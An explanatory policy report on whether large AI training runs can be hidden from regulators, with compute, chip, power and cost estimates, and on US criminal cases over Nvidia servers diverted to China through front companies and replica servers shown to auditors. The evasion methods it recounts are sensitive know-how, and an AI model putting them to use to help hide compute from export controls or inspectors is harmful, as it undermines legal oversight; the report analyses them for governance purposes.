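# Covert AI training: whether large amounts of computing power can be obtained and used in secret

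## What it would mean to train an AI model in secret

Covert AI training means building a large AI model while keeping some authority, supplier or rival government from finding out. Whether anyone could do this at scale matters because two kinds of law depend on the answer. The European Union and California place duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of computation. The United States restricts who may buy its most powerful AI chips, and since November 2026 it also restricts chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Neither kind of law has any grip on a user whom the authorities cannot find. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, makes the point about training rules in particular: they become unenforceable if developers can hide their hardware. (Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence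 Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours strict international limits on AI.)

### Training, chips and clouds

Developers train a model by feeding it text or other data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the processing capacity of chips, and the same chips can often do either. Training a large model is one long job that produces a file of weights, while inference consists of many small jobs that continue for as long as people use the model.

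Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The total is usually calculated as about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Rahman lists 3.3 × 10^24 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and, from estimates by the research group Epoch AI, 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. A run counts as frontier if it is about as large as the largest of its time, so a frontier run from 2023 may be mid-sized a few years later.

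A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, would need several centuries to perform 10^25 FLOP, so developers use fast links to join thousands of chips into a cluster that can work on one job. Analysts commonly measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match its capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reserves "large-scale" for thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The chips in a cluster have to exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to put them in one place. Training can be distributed across several sites, but this is less efficient.

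Many developers rent computing power instead of owning a cluster. They rent from a cloud provider, a company that lets out computing capacity (US rules call the service "infrastructure as a service"), or from a reseller, which buys or rents capacity or hardware and sells it on. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) explains that authorities have much more control over rented computing power than over chips a developer owns. Nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, and a buyer can pool many small purchases into one large cluster that no seller sees. A rental, however, lasts only as long as the provider allows. The provider bills by the chip-hour, so it knows how much each customer uses and can convert those hours into an approximate number of operations. But it may not know who the customer really is. When Egan and Heim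 wrote, US cloud providers had no duty to check, which led to proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) rules.

### The rules that secrecy would defeat

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law places duties on the developer. The EU AI Act requires general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP to undergo safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26. According to Rahman's summary, it requires transparency and incident reports from developers above that threshold, forbids them from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and sets penalties of up to $1 million. On the figures above, GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-5 all exceed the European threshold but fall short of the Californian one. From October 2023 until it was revoked in January 2025, Executive Order 14110 also required developers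 to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

These laws depend on the number of operations used in training, which an outsider cannot observe. The developer knows the number, and a cloud provider can estimate it from its bills, but a regulator who has heard from neither must start from the hardware. That is why some researchers want rules on clusters as well as on models. A 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues, which Rahman examines, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP by international agreement and would register and monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100e. Such a plan would apply to many more people, who would then have a reason to hide their activity.

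US export controls depend on how powerful a chip is and who will end up using it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them, first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any country under a US arms embargo. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), there are more than 20 of these countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. Exporters also need a licence for Macau and some other countries, and for companies with headquarters in China, Macau or an embargoed country, wherever those companies operate. Licences for China were almost impossible to get until January 2026, when BIS relaxed its policy for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100. Officials now judge applications to ship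 those chips to China case by case, on conditions that include testing by an independent US laboratory and a cap on volume (Federal Register, 2026). The change did not cover Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation, or Chinese companies' sites in third countries, for which BIS kept a presumption of denial.

The US approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, but China then limited imports to reduce its dependence on US technology. AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips by November 17, but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

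Two days later a broader rule took effect. It bears directly on secret training because it covers remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network without importing them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter has "knowledge" that the site will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold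 is roughly 760 H100s. Networked data centres that work together count as one. Sites that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt.

The same rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, which means sending goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Congress may add further restrictions. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the text of a defence bill on December 8 that would make businesses track their chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told them that the bill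 would also ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. The House had not yet voted on it.

The word "knowledge" in the November rule makes the licence requirement depend on what the exporter knows about the customer's identity. If a Chinese parent company hides behind someone else's paperwork, the exporter doesn't know the fact that triggers the requirement. BIS tries to close this gap by requiring data centres and exporters to look into their customers' direct and indirect ownership. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from cases where it failed.

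### Four things to hide

Someone who trains a model in secret may want to hide who they are, that they have the hardware, where it is, or the purpose of the job it is running. People often treat these as the same thing, but hiding one does little to hide the others.

Suppose a company that cannot legally get US chips rents 2,000 H100s for three months through a front company. The name on the contract hides only the real user's identity. The cloud provider still knows that one customer has 2,000 chips, which building they are in, and that they ran day and night for the whole period, which would be odd if the front company claimed to be, say, a small web business. If the company instead buys smuggled chips and installs them in its own data center, no cloud provider has records of the job, but the company has to power and cool the building, and sellers, shippers and electricians know something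 about the operation.

Baker and colleagues separate two tasks for an inspector who wants to rule out undeclared computing. The first is to account for everything that known data centres do, which concerns what the computing is for. The second is to establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips, which concerns who has the chips and where they are. Satellite images can help find a hidden building, but they are nearly useless for determining what a known data centre is running. For that, an inspector needs records, measurements from the site, or a person on the inside.

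Which of the four is worth trying to hide depends on the size of the training run. Rahman holds that nobody can conceal a frontier-scale data centre, because its power use and physical footprint are too large for anyone watching the grid or satellite images to miss. If that is right, an actor who wants to do a frontier run at a single site cannot hide the building and has to lie about who is using it or what for. A smaller run leaves more choice about what to hide, and a small enough one may cross no threshold in the EU or California, so the developer would have nothing to hide from either.

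### Who is hiding, and from whom

For a criminal group, "covert" means hidden from nearly everyone. The cloud provider, the payment company or the police could expose the group, and no government will shelter it if one of them becomes suspicious. The group most needs to hide its identity, because a provider that learns who its customer is can close the account.

A company hiding from a foreign regulator has a much easier task. It can have offices, staff and a bank account, and may even publish and promote the model. It only has to hide a particular fact from the regulator, such as who ultimately uses a set of chips in a third country or how large a run was. In Rahman's scenario, for example, a well-funded developer keeps each of its clusters below the size that would require registration and does not report the model.

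What such a company needs to hide also changes with the law. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that Chinese users had access to controlled US chips through the cloud without any formal oversight, so a company had little reason to disguise such a rental. Since November 2026, the same rental may require a licence if it is large enough. BIS has also made claims about the legal status of earlier deployments, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". Evidence that Chinese companies used US chips abroad before the new rule therefore does not by itself show that they trained models covertly or committed a crime.

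If a state trains a model in secret, or a firm does so with its government's protection, the police will not raid the data centre and the grid operator will not report it. The state still has to hide the training from foreign intelligence services. No treaty yet caps the size of training runs, but under a future agreement that did, the state would also have to hide from inspectors. Foreigners may know that the data centre exists but not what runs inside it. Baker and colleagues consider the hardest case, "states determined to conceal non-compliance". They think that chip security features, monitoring devices, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work could eventually expose a violation, but they expect determined states to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes could start sooner. Their value depends on how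 many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and a state has more ways than a company to secure loyalty.

### Capability without a large run

A malicious actor may not need to train a large model, because stealing the weights of an existing one provides the product of the whole training run and leaves only the need for enough chips for inference. Open-weight models don't have to be stolen. Anyone can download Llama 3.1-405B, whose training took almost four times the EU threshold, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular use. Rahman treats the original training, or pretraining, as the hardest phase to carry out covertly and fine-tuning as relatively easy. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant to put export controls on some model weights, but BIS never enforced the rule and removed the provision in November 2026.

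For a criminal group, these routes are probably more attractive than a secret training run because they require far less hardware and money. They are less useful to a government or company that wants a model well ahead of any it could copy. Training such a model still takes a very large run, which needs the chips, power and people that are hardest to hide.

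## Calculations of the chips, money and electricity a run needs

The amount of hardware a secret developer would have to hide depends mostly on the number of parameters in the model (N) and the number of training tokens (D). These give the compute (C) through the formula C = 6ND. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the chips do per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working backwards to find how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

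The company Prime Intellect trained a small model, INTELLECT-1, over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) lists it with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, so its training took 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and with 14.8 trillion training tokens the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion would make the result 18 times too high.

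### From operations to chips, power and money

An H100 can in theory perform just under 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but in practice it spends much of its time waiting for data. The table below assumes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the maximum. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 6.9 million chip-hours. A developer who wants to finish in 100 days (2,400 hours) therefore needs about 2,900 chips.

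The chip draws up to 700 watts. Servers, network equipment and cooling add to this, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the total for a data centre at roughly twice the rated power of its chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 2,900 chips need about 4 megawatts (MW).

Rental prices vary more, so the table uses two figures for mid-October from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026): $2.74 per chip-hour in an index of transactions at specialist AI clouds, and a median of $3.53 per chip-hour across 36 advertised prices. The table's last column compares each run with Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. Colossus 2 has the largest known computing capacity of any data centre, about 1.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

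| Run (FLOP) | Chip-hours | H100s for 100 days | Power | Rental cost | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.69 million | 290 | 0.4 MW | $1.9–2.5 million | 0.02% |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | 2,900 | 4 MW | $19–25 million | 0.2% |
| 10^26 | 69 million | 29,000 | 40 MW | $190–250 million | 2% |
| 10^27 | 690 million | 290,000 | 400 MW | $1.9–2.5 billion | 19% |

A developer can only use these prices if there are chips to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026 customers had taken all on-demand capacity. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March. A developer could also buy chips, but AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while renting one H100 for 100 days at the October price costs about $4,100. Buying chips for a single run therefore costs several times as much up front, although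 the buyer keeps them.

Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now part of SpaceX), offers a check on the table. Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million at rental prices of around $2 per H100-hour. For a run of that size, the table's assumptions would give 350 million chip-hours, about 40% more than Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, close to the 1.4 assumed here. The check is rough because the estimates of both the operations and the chip-hours rely on vague public statements by xAI. Still, it suggests that a skilled team could manage with perhaps 30% fewer chips than the table shows, though an unskilled team would need more.

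### How large these runs are by the standards of late 2026

Grok 4's training run is the largest whose size is publicly known, and it falls between the last two rows. The largest runs of late 2026 are probably bigger. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so one more year at that pace would give about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. This is an extrapolation, because leading developers rarely publish the figure, but the hardware for such a run exists. Epoch AI's article on decentralised training estimated that a gigawatt site could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. By these standards, a run of 10^24 FLOP is small, runs of 10^25 and 10^26 are mid-sized, and a frontier run is about 10^27 or more.

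A mid-sized run uses very little of a modern data centre's capacity. On the table's assumptions, Colossus 2 could finish a 10^25 run in under five hours and a 10^27 run in 19 days. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Capacity has grown quickly. In September 2024 the largest site that Epoch AI had tracked held about 100,000 H100e and would have taken most of a year to finish a 10^27 run.

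The largest AI data center by electrical capacity is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates its computing equipment at 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A 10^27 run would draw half as much electricity as San Diego, which uses about 800 MW on average, for more than three months. A 10^25 run would use about as much electricity in total as one wind turbine generates in a year.

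The world has enough chips to supply any run in the table many times over. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The total sold had tripled within the year, and the essay expected similar growth in 2026, to around 60 million. A 10^25 run needs only about one in 7,000 of the chips sold by the end of 2025, and a 10^27 run about one in 70.

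Who owns the chips matters more than how many there are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the 2025 stock to five US companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) and just over 5% to Chinese companies, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. That 5% is about a million H100e, more than three times the number in the last row of the table. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. This is roughly 105,000 H100e, enough to finish a 10^26 run in about a month if Huawei's chips perform as well in practice as their specifications suggest, which they may not. So the Chinese government could probably do a mid-sized run in secret without smuggling or renting any chips. A criminal group has no such stock and has to get its chips from someone else.

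### Why a slower run saves so few chips

A developer who wants to attract less attention could use fewer chips for longer. The number of chip-hours stays the same, so a run that takes twice as long needs half the chips and half the power. In principle, the 2,900 chips in the second row could complete a 10^26 run in 1,000 days.

A long training run falls behind as AI research advances. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, with a 90% confidence interval of two to six. A rival that also had 2,900 chips could leave them idle for about 940 days, start training with the newest methods, and have an equally good model at the end of the same 1,000 days. The slow developer would have paid for two and a half years of electricity, and risked discovery throughout, without gaining any advantage.

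The same reasoning gives a general limit on the length of a run. Suppose that a developer has a deadline Y years away and starts after waiting s years. Let g be the combined rate at which chips, algorithms and budgets improve. The work that the developer can do by the deadline is then proportional to e^(gs) × (Y − s). Waiting raises the first factor and shortens the time left, and the product is greatest when Y − s = 1/g. The longest run worth doing is therefore

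T = 1/(hardware growth + algorithmic growth + spending growth).

These are continuous rates, so a yearly multiple enters the formula as its natural logarithm. Epoch AI's analysis of training length uses 1.35 for the improvement in chip performance per dollar and 3 for algorithms, and its trends page has the cost of frontier training growing by 3.5 times a year. The logarithms are 0.30, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.65, and T is 0.38 years, or about four and a half months. (Epoch AI's newer hardware figure, 1.49, barely changes this.)

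The run length T is longer if the spending term is left out. Epoch AI omits it from its own main estimate because a company can add newly bought chips to a run that is under way. That estimate is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2. A covert developer with a fixed budget would also omit the term. If the developer couldn't replace its chips either, only the algorithmic term would remain, and T would be about 11 months. An international agreement that slowed AI research would lengthen T further. The formula also assumes that the developer wants the best model it can get by some date. A government that needs one particular capability, and doesn't mind if others have had it for a year, has less reason to hurry.

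None of this changes the table much. A 10^25 run needs about 2,100 chips if it lasts 4.5 months and 1,100 if it lasts 8.6 months. Rahman assumes a hidden developer could take up to two years, in which case 400 chips would be enough. Even a two-year run reduces the number of chips by a factor of about seven, which is less than the difference between one row and the next.

### Costs beyond the final run

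The table gives the cost of one successful run, but developers first train many smaller models to compare designs and mixtures of data, and some of those attempts fail. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says a company wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and expensive run. A covert developer can avoid some of this experimentation by copying published methods, but it still has to get them working on its own cluster, and a large run that goes wrong in its second month wastes millions of dollars.

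Salaries are the other large item. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that hardware made up 47 to 67% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, including staff and the compute for experiments. At those proportions, a developer spends another 50 cents to $1.10 for each dollar spent on chips. The share could be quite different for a small team that copies an existing design. For secrecy, the people probably matter more than their pay, since any engineer who can keep thousands of chips working together could also disclose the project.

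Training data costs money to collect and clean but is easy to conceal. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, a 10^25 FLOP run would train a model of about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. At around four bytes per token, that much plain text would fit on a single large hard disk.

The 6ND formula covers only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that follows. In this later stage, the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. The chips spend most of their time generating attempts, at a rate limited by the speed of their memory. As Epoch AI explains, generation can therefore take more chip-hours than adjusting the parameters, even though it involves fewer operations. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used four times as much compute to generate attempts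 as to train on them. A developer who does a lot of reinforcement learning will need more chip-hours than the table gives for the same number of FLOP. But the chips that generate attempts don't need to be so closely connected, so this work is easier to spread out.

### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

Better algorithms reduce the compute a secret developer needs, which changes the relevant row of the table. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after a run of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for the same capability has fallen by a factor of three every year since, a developer in December 2026 could match it with about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That would take 100 days on 100 H100s and cost around $650,000. The estimate is very uncertain. At the slow end of Epoch AI's range, a factor of two each year, the developer would need 450 chips for the same 100 days and $3 million. At the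 fast end, it would need only seven chips. Some of the best methods are trade secrets, and an outsider would have to do without them until someone published or leaked them.

As algorithms improve, the models just below a law's fixed compute threshold get better every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained today with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP would match one trained two years ago with almost 9 × 10^25. The new model's developer would still have no duties under the EU's rules for the largest models. Thresholds that count chips have the same weakness, because better algorithms make the same chips more useful each year. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access starts at roughly 760 H100s, which in 100 days could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, most of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

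Regulators could lower the thresholds to keep up, but they would then have many more developers to supervise. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP, the Californian threshold, by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Regulators have less need to lower a threshold meant only to catch the most powerful models of the day, because frontier developers put most of their gains into larger runs and stay well above it. Even among these models, compute is an imperfect guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute to train as GPT-5, but evaluators did not find it markedly better, according to Transformer.

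### Size and visibility

These calculations can establish only the minimum resources a run needs. A run of 10^25 operations requires millions of chip-hours on something like an H100, more than most criminal groups could obtain without stealing computing time. A run of 10^27 operations costs billions of dollars, so only states and very large companies could plausibly carry one out.

The number of chips alone doesn't determine whether anyone would notice a run. A new 4 MW load in an ordinary warehouse might prompt questions from the electricity company, while the same load inside a 500 MW data centre would be less than 1% of the total. Even a building made for a 10^26 run could escape public notice, because Epoch AI generally tracks US sites from about 100 MW upwards and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. However, the 29,000 chips for such a building would still have to come from a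 seller.

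## Court records of AI servers diverted through front companies

Much of the public evidence on how restricted chips reach hidden buyers comes from US criminal cases. The largest involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors allege that one of its co-founders and several others used a company in Southeast Asia to send Supermicro servers to China. One defendant has pleaded guilty, another denies the charges and awaits trial, and two are fugitives, so most of this account is still allegation. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia.

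### The Supermicro case

A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the first indictment on March 19, 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises it, referring to Supermicro as "the U.S. Manufacturer" and the Southeast Asian buyer as "Company-1". Of the three defendants, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

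According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives at Company-1 to order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, although nobody had a licence to send them there. Supermicro's internal approval depended on who the end user was, so the defendants and Company-1 allegedly produced false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

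The March release puts Company-1's purchases in 2024 and 2025 at about $2.5 billion, but the only diversion it values is that of at least $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a scheme to divert more than $2.5 billion. An FBI official quoted in the release refers to "hundreds of servers", which fits the $510 million figure better.

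Neither sum comes with a chip count, but a price from another case allows a rough estimate. Prosecutors in California say that a dealer there ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million, or $280,000 each. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers with 14,500 chips. If newer models cost twice as much, it would buy about 7,250 chips, still more than twice the 2,900 H100s that could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The full $2.5 billion would buy between 35,000 and 71,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. However, the release mentions multiple customers and delivery locations, so the chips probably didn't all end up in one cluster.

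### Replica servers and the limits of inspection

In August 2025, Supermicro audited servers it had sold, including those at a warehouse rented by Company-1. Prosecutors say the real machines were already in China by then, and the defendants had staged thousands of non-working replicas for the auditors to find. The Commerce Department later arranged its own inspection. Before it took place, surveillance cameras allegedly filmed Sun and another broker unpacking some of the same replicas, putting labels and serial-number stickers on them, and packing them into Supermicro's boxes.

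The release describes the second episode as an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't give the outcome. Either way, the servers were gone before the inspectors arrived. The method also shows that an inspection establishes little if the inspector only counts boxes and checks serial numbers against a list. To learn more, an inspector has to open the machines and switch them on, or have the chips authenticate themselves.

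An auditor could also have noticed, without opening anything, that it was commercially odd to keep the servers in storage, since they earn money only when they run. At $1.70 per chip-hour, the rate customers were paying on one-year contracts in October 2025, the owner of a thousand eight-chip servers left in their boxes would forgo about $330,000 in rent every day. A new data centre can be late, so idle stock proves nothing by itself, but a buyer with thousands of expensive servers in storage ought to be able to say which building they are for and when it will have power.

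### Pleas and denials

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027. The plea makes the existence of a diversion scheme much harder to dispute, but it doesn't prove the prosecutors' allegations against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and left the company's board. Chang has not appeared in court.

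Supermicro says that employees deceived it. In August it said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, and in December it told Reuters that "three rogue individuals" had subverted its compliance process. In the indictment, prosecutors also say that the defendants deceived the compliance team, but one of the three was a co-founder who sat on the board. If the charges are true, that co-founder knew where the servers were really going, while the staff responsible for checking did not.

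### Megaspeed and the December indictment

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth person to the case, the Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shao, Liaw and Chang in an indictment that replaces the earlier one. Sun is not among the three because he had already pleaded guilty. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, and for its customers, and coordinated the shipments to China. In a statement quoted in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the attorney general said that Shao used his own companies "as a front" to hide whom the orders were for. Prosecutors say that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military,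 and that one of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems.

Megaspeed quickly became a large Nvidia customer, and later its largest in Southeast Asia. Alice Huang founded the company in 2023, and Nvidia gave it a "coveted stamp of approval" within four days, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Four days is little time to find out who is behind a new company, which also has no record to examine.

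The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the government's own chronology. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, US agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Huang, whom the statement describes as Megaspeed's CEO. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

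Supermicro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, before Nvidia did. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes what allegedly happened next. Inquisitr's newsroom produced the article with AI tools, drawing on the Associated Press, so the details deserve some caution. According to this account of the indictment, Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Supermicro's compliance process. Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia's ban, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256.

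If this is right, the identity check did its job and still failed to stop the business. Supermicro correctly decided that it should not sell to Megaspeed. The refusal applied to a name, and someone inside the company allegedly helped to supply a different one. At eight chips per server, the order for 1,000 servers would have contained about 8,000 chips, almost three times as many as a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs. (This order may overlap with the $2.5 billion of purchases by Company-1, so the two shouldn't be added together.)

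Megaspeed was still not on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist on November 10, 2026, almost a year and a half after the inspection in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). A supplier who relied on official lists would have found no warning. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that Commerce had also paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request. There can be good reasons to keep a criminal investigation quiet, but other sellers meanwhile have less information about the company.

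### Who controlled the companies

The Megaspeed case also shows why authorities look beyond a company's named directors for its beneficial owner, the person who actually owns or controls it. The indictment refers to an "Owner-1" of Megaspeed. According to *Chinese CEO charged by US for illegal Nvidia shipments held director role* (Liang, 2026), Owner-1 was a director and managing director only from March to November 2023 but allegedly kept a leadership role afterwards. A source told Reuters that Owner-1 is Alice Huang. The indictment neither names nor charges her.

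Singapore's government says Huang was once Megaspeed's CEO, chairwoman and one of its key controllers. Its police investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). However, they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue. Some US officials suspect Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

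Shao's businesses were easier to look up. Liang found in Singapore's company register that Shao had been a director of Lettall Holding (Singapore) from September 2020 to November 2025. The firm is wholly owned by Jiangsu Lettall Electronic, a Shanghai-listed parts maker with over 2,000 employees. Shao is the parent company's chairman and controlling shareholder. In 2023 the parent announced that its Singapore unit would invest $50 million in renting out AI computing power. At least some of the companies around Shao were therefore real businesses with published accounts, and anyone who checked the register would have found a Chinese parent. US rules already required a licence for sales to a Chinese-headquartered company's foreign units. An ownership check can catch that arrangement, but it is much less useful when an unrelated company agrees to place the order.

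Megaspeed says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and complies with US export controls. When the case drew wide public attention in November 2026, the company said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A thorough count would be useful evidence if the people doing it tested the machines. Neither Shao nor Jiangsu Lettall has responded publicly to the charges.

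Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government, and has delayed a quarterly filing while it examines possible export violations. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), told the Senate in early December that Nvidia had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted its chips. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports his explanation that diversion is hard to control because it probably happens at the "customer's customer's customer". He has also acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, so he isn't a detached witness. His general point is still fair, because Nvidia sells chips to server makers, which sell servers to cloud providers and resellers, and each of them may know only the next buyer. But Nvidia already knew of Megaspeed, which it had approved as a partner.

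### Smaller cases

The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest on October 1, 2026 of Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer, an equipment reseller near Los Angeles. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors say that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others bought restricted servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with papers that named acceptable end users and destinations (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). $300 million would buy over 1,000 servers at $280,000 each.

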